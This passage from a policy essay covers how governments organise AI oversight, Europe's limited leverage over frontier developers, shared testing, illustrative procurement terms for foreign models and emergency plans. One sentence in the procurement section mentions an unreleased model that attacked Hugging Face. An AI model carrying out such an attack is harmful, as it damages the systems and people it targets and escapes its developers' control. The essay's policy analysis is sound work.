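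Other governments divide the work differently. Denmark created a digital ministry in 2022 from tasks that three other ministries had handled. Heijmans and colleagues report that France left its AI strategy with three existing ministries and set up its testing institute, INESIA, to coordinate existing bodies. When a single ministry is in charge, it is clear who must answer for a failure, but that ministry has to both promote and regulate AI, and these aims conflict. Several ministries can check each other, but each may wait for another to act. A law can reduce both problems by naming one responsible minister and letting the testing institute report directly to parliament.

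Better drafting can't easily fix the limits of the EU AI Office's mandate. The Office supervises frontier developers but has no role in defence or national security, which the EU leaves to its member states. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could fall to the Office, a national regulator and an intelligence service at once. The EU could write procedures for them to share information, but it could not give the Office the powers of an intelligence service by amending the AI Act.

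### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments can't inspect a frontier developer's laboratory, because it is in another country. Even Europe as a whole has limited influence. Negele and colleagues, mostly at RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, estimate that Europe hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States roughly 75 percent. Excluding Google DeepMind's London laboratory, Europe produced three notable models in 2024, while the United States produced 40 and China 15.

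They also find that many European governments know too little about frontier AI. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the British institute's initial £100 million. Germany had no comparable institute and did not take part in the international network of such bodies. Such a country depends heavily on what foreign companies choose to tell it.

Europe has two strong sources of bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The EU also controls access to a single market of about 440 million consumers, and it has made that access conditional before, for example by requiring Switzerland to accept free movement of people. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU could set similar conditions for AI, such as assurances about a model's capabilities or commitments to provide computing power.

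Using either lever is risky. ASML relies on American technology and staff, China could retaliate against tighter export controls, and Europe depends on the United States for security and cloud services. Europe could also lose access to models. A Biden administration rule, since revoked, would have capped chip exports to 18 EU members. A small country outside the EU has even less to bargain with.

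Negele and colleagues mainly recommend that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report", preferably within six months. They argue that mistakes would be expensive, since hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changed. They model the proposal on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but after a year governments had fully implemented only 43 of that report's 383 recommendations, about 11 percent. A new report could clarify who should do what, but it would also give governments a respectable reason to postpone measures they could start now.

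Shared testing is one such measure, and the Clingendael comparison gives several examples. Singapore maintains open-source tools for testing language models. Britain's institute has published Inspect, a testing platform that other governments can use. France's INESIA joined institutes from other countries in an exercise on evaluating AI agents. A small country could specialise in testing AI in its own language, or in testing the systems its hospitals use, and exchange results with others. It would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

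Procurement may give governments more leverage than their AI strategies usually reflect. Denmark wants AI to save its public sector at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs, and suppliers will want the contracts to provide it. Negele and colleagues leave open how European governments should structure such purchases, but propose sorting uses by how much European control each one needs. Military systems may require full control, while an ordinary office tool may not.

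For a foreign model in a hospital or a benefits office, a contract could contain these conditions:

1. The supplier provides the results of independent safety tests before the contract starts and after every major update.
2. It reports serious incidents within 72 hours, including those that involve its unreleased models.
3. It gives 90 days' notice before it withdraws the model or substantially changes its behaviour.
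4. The agency can export its data and switch to another supplier within 30 days.
5. If the supplier breaks condition 1 or 2, the agency may end the contract without paying compensation.

The figures are illustrative. The second condition matters because the model that attacked Hugging Face was not on sale, so an ordinary product contract would probably not have covered it. A company might refuse these terms from one small government, but several governments could adopt the same contract and buy together. The conditions would still bind only suppliers that want public contracts, and a developer that published its model for free download would have no obligations to the buyers.

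A government can make an emergency plan without the developer's consent. The more of its 50 million hours Denmark saves with AI, the harder it would be to replace the systems overnight, because the staff who once did the work may have left. To prepare, a government can keep paper procedures for paying benefits and rehearse a week without its main foreign supplier. These steps reduce the damage from an outage, a trade dispute or a dangerous model, but not the chance that a company abroad builds such a model.

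### Where better drafting stops helping

SB 1047 and SB 53 are the best evidence that wording can make a difference. Both bills had the same author, governor and compute threshold, but SB 53 imposed fewer burdens and became law a year after SB 1047 was vetoed. The new wording can't be the only reason, because by then companies had had another year to get used to the idea of regulation and the governor had a report from experts he had chosen.

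In Britain, by contrast, a ready text would have helped only if a minister had wanted to use it. Ministers had already promised a narrow bill for a few companies, roughly what a cautious drafter would have recommended, and they still didn't introduce it. Similarly, the US Congress could turn the accord into law with a fairly short bill if it had the votes.

Drafting helps least when a government lacks leverage over developers, because no national law can create a domestic frontier developer or force a foreign one to open its laboratory. Such a government should probably put its limited effort into contracts, joint tests and emergency plans before it writes detailed duties for companies it can't reach. The EU is an exception because its market is large enough that developers will accept such duties to sell there, but even the EU can't be sure they will keep offering their most capable models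 in Europe.
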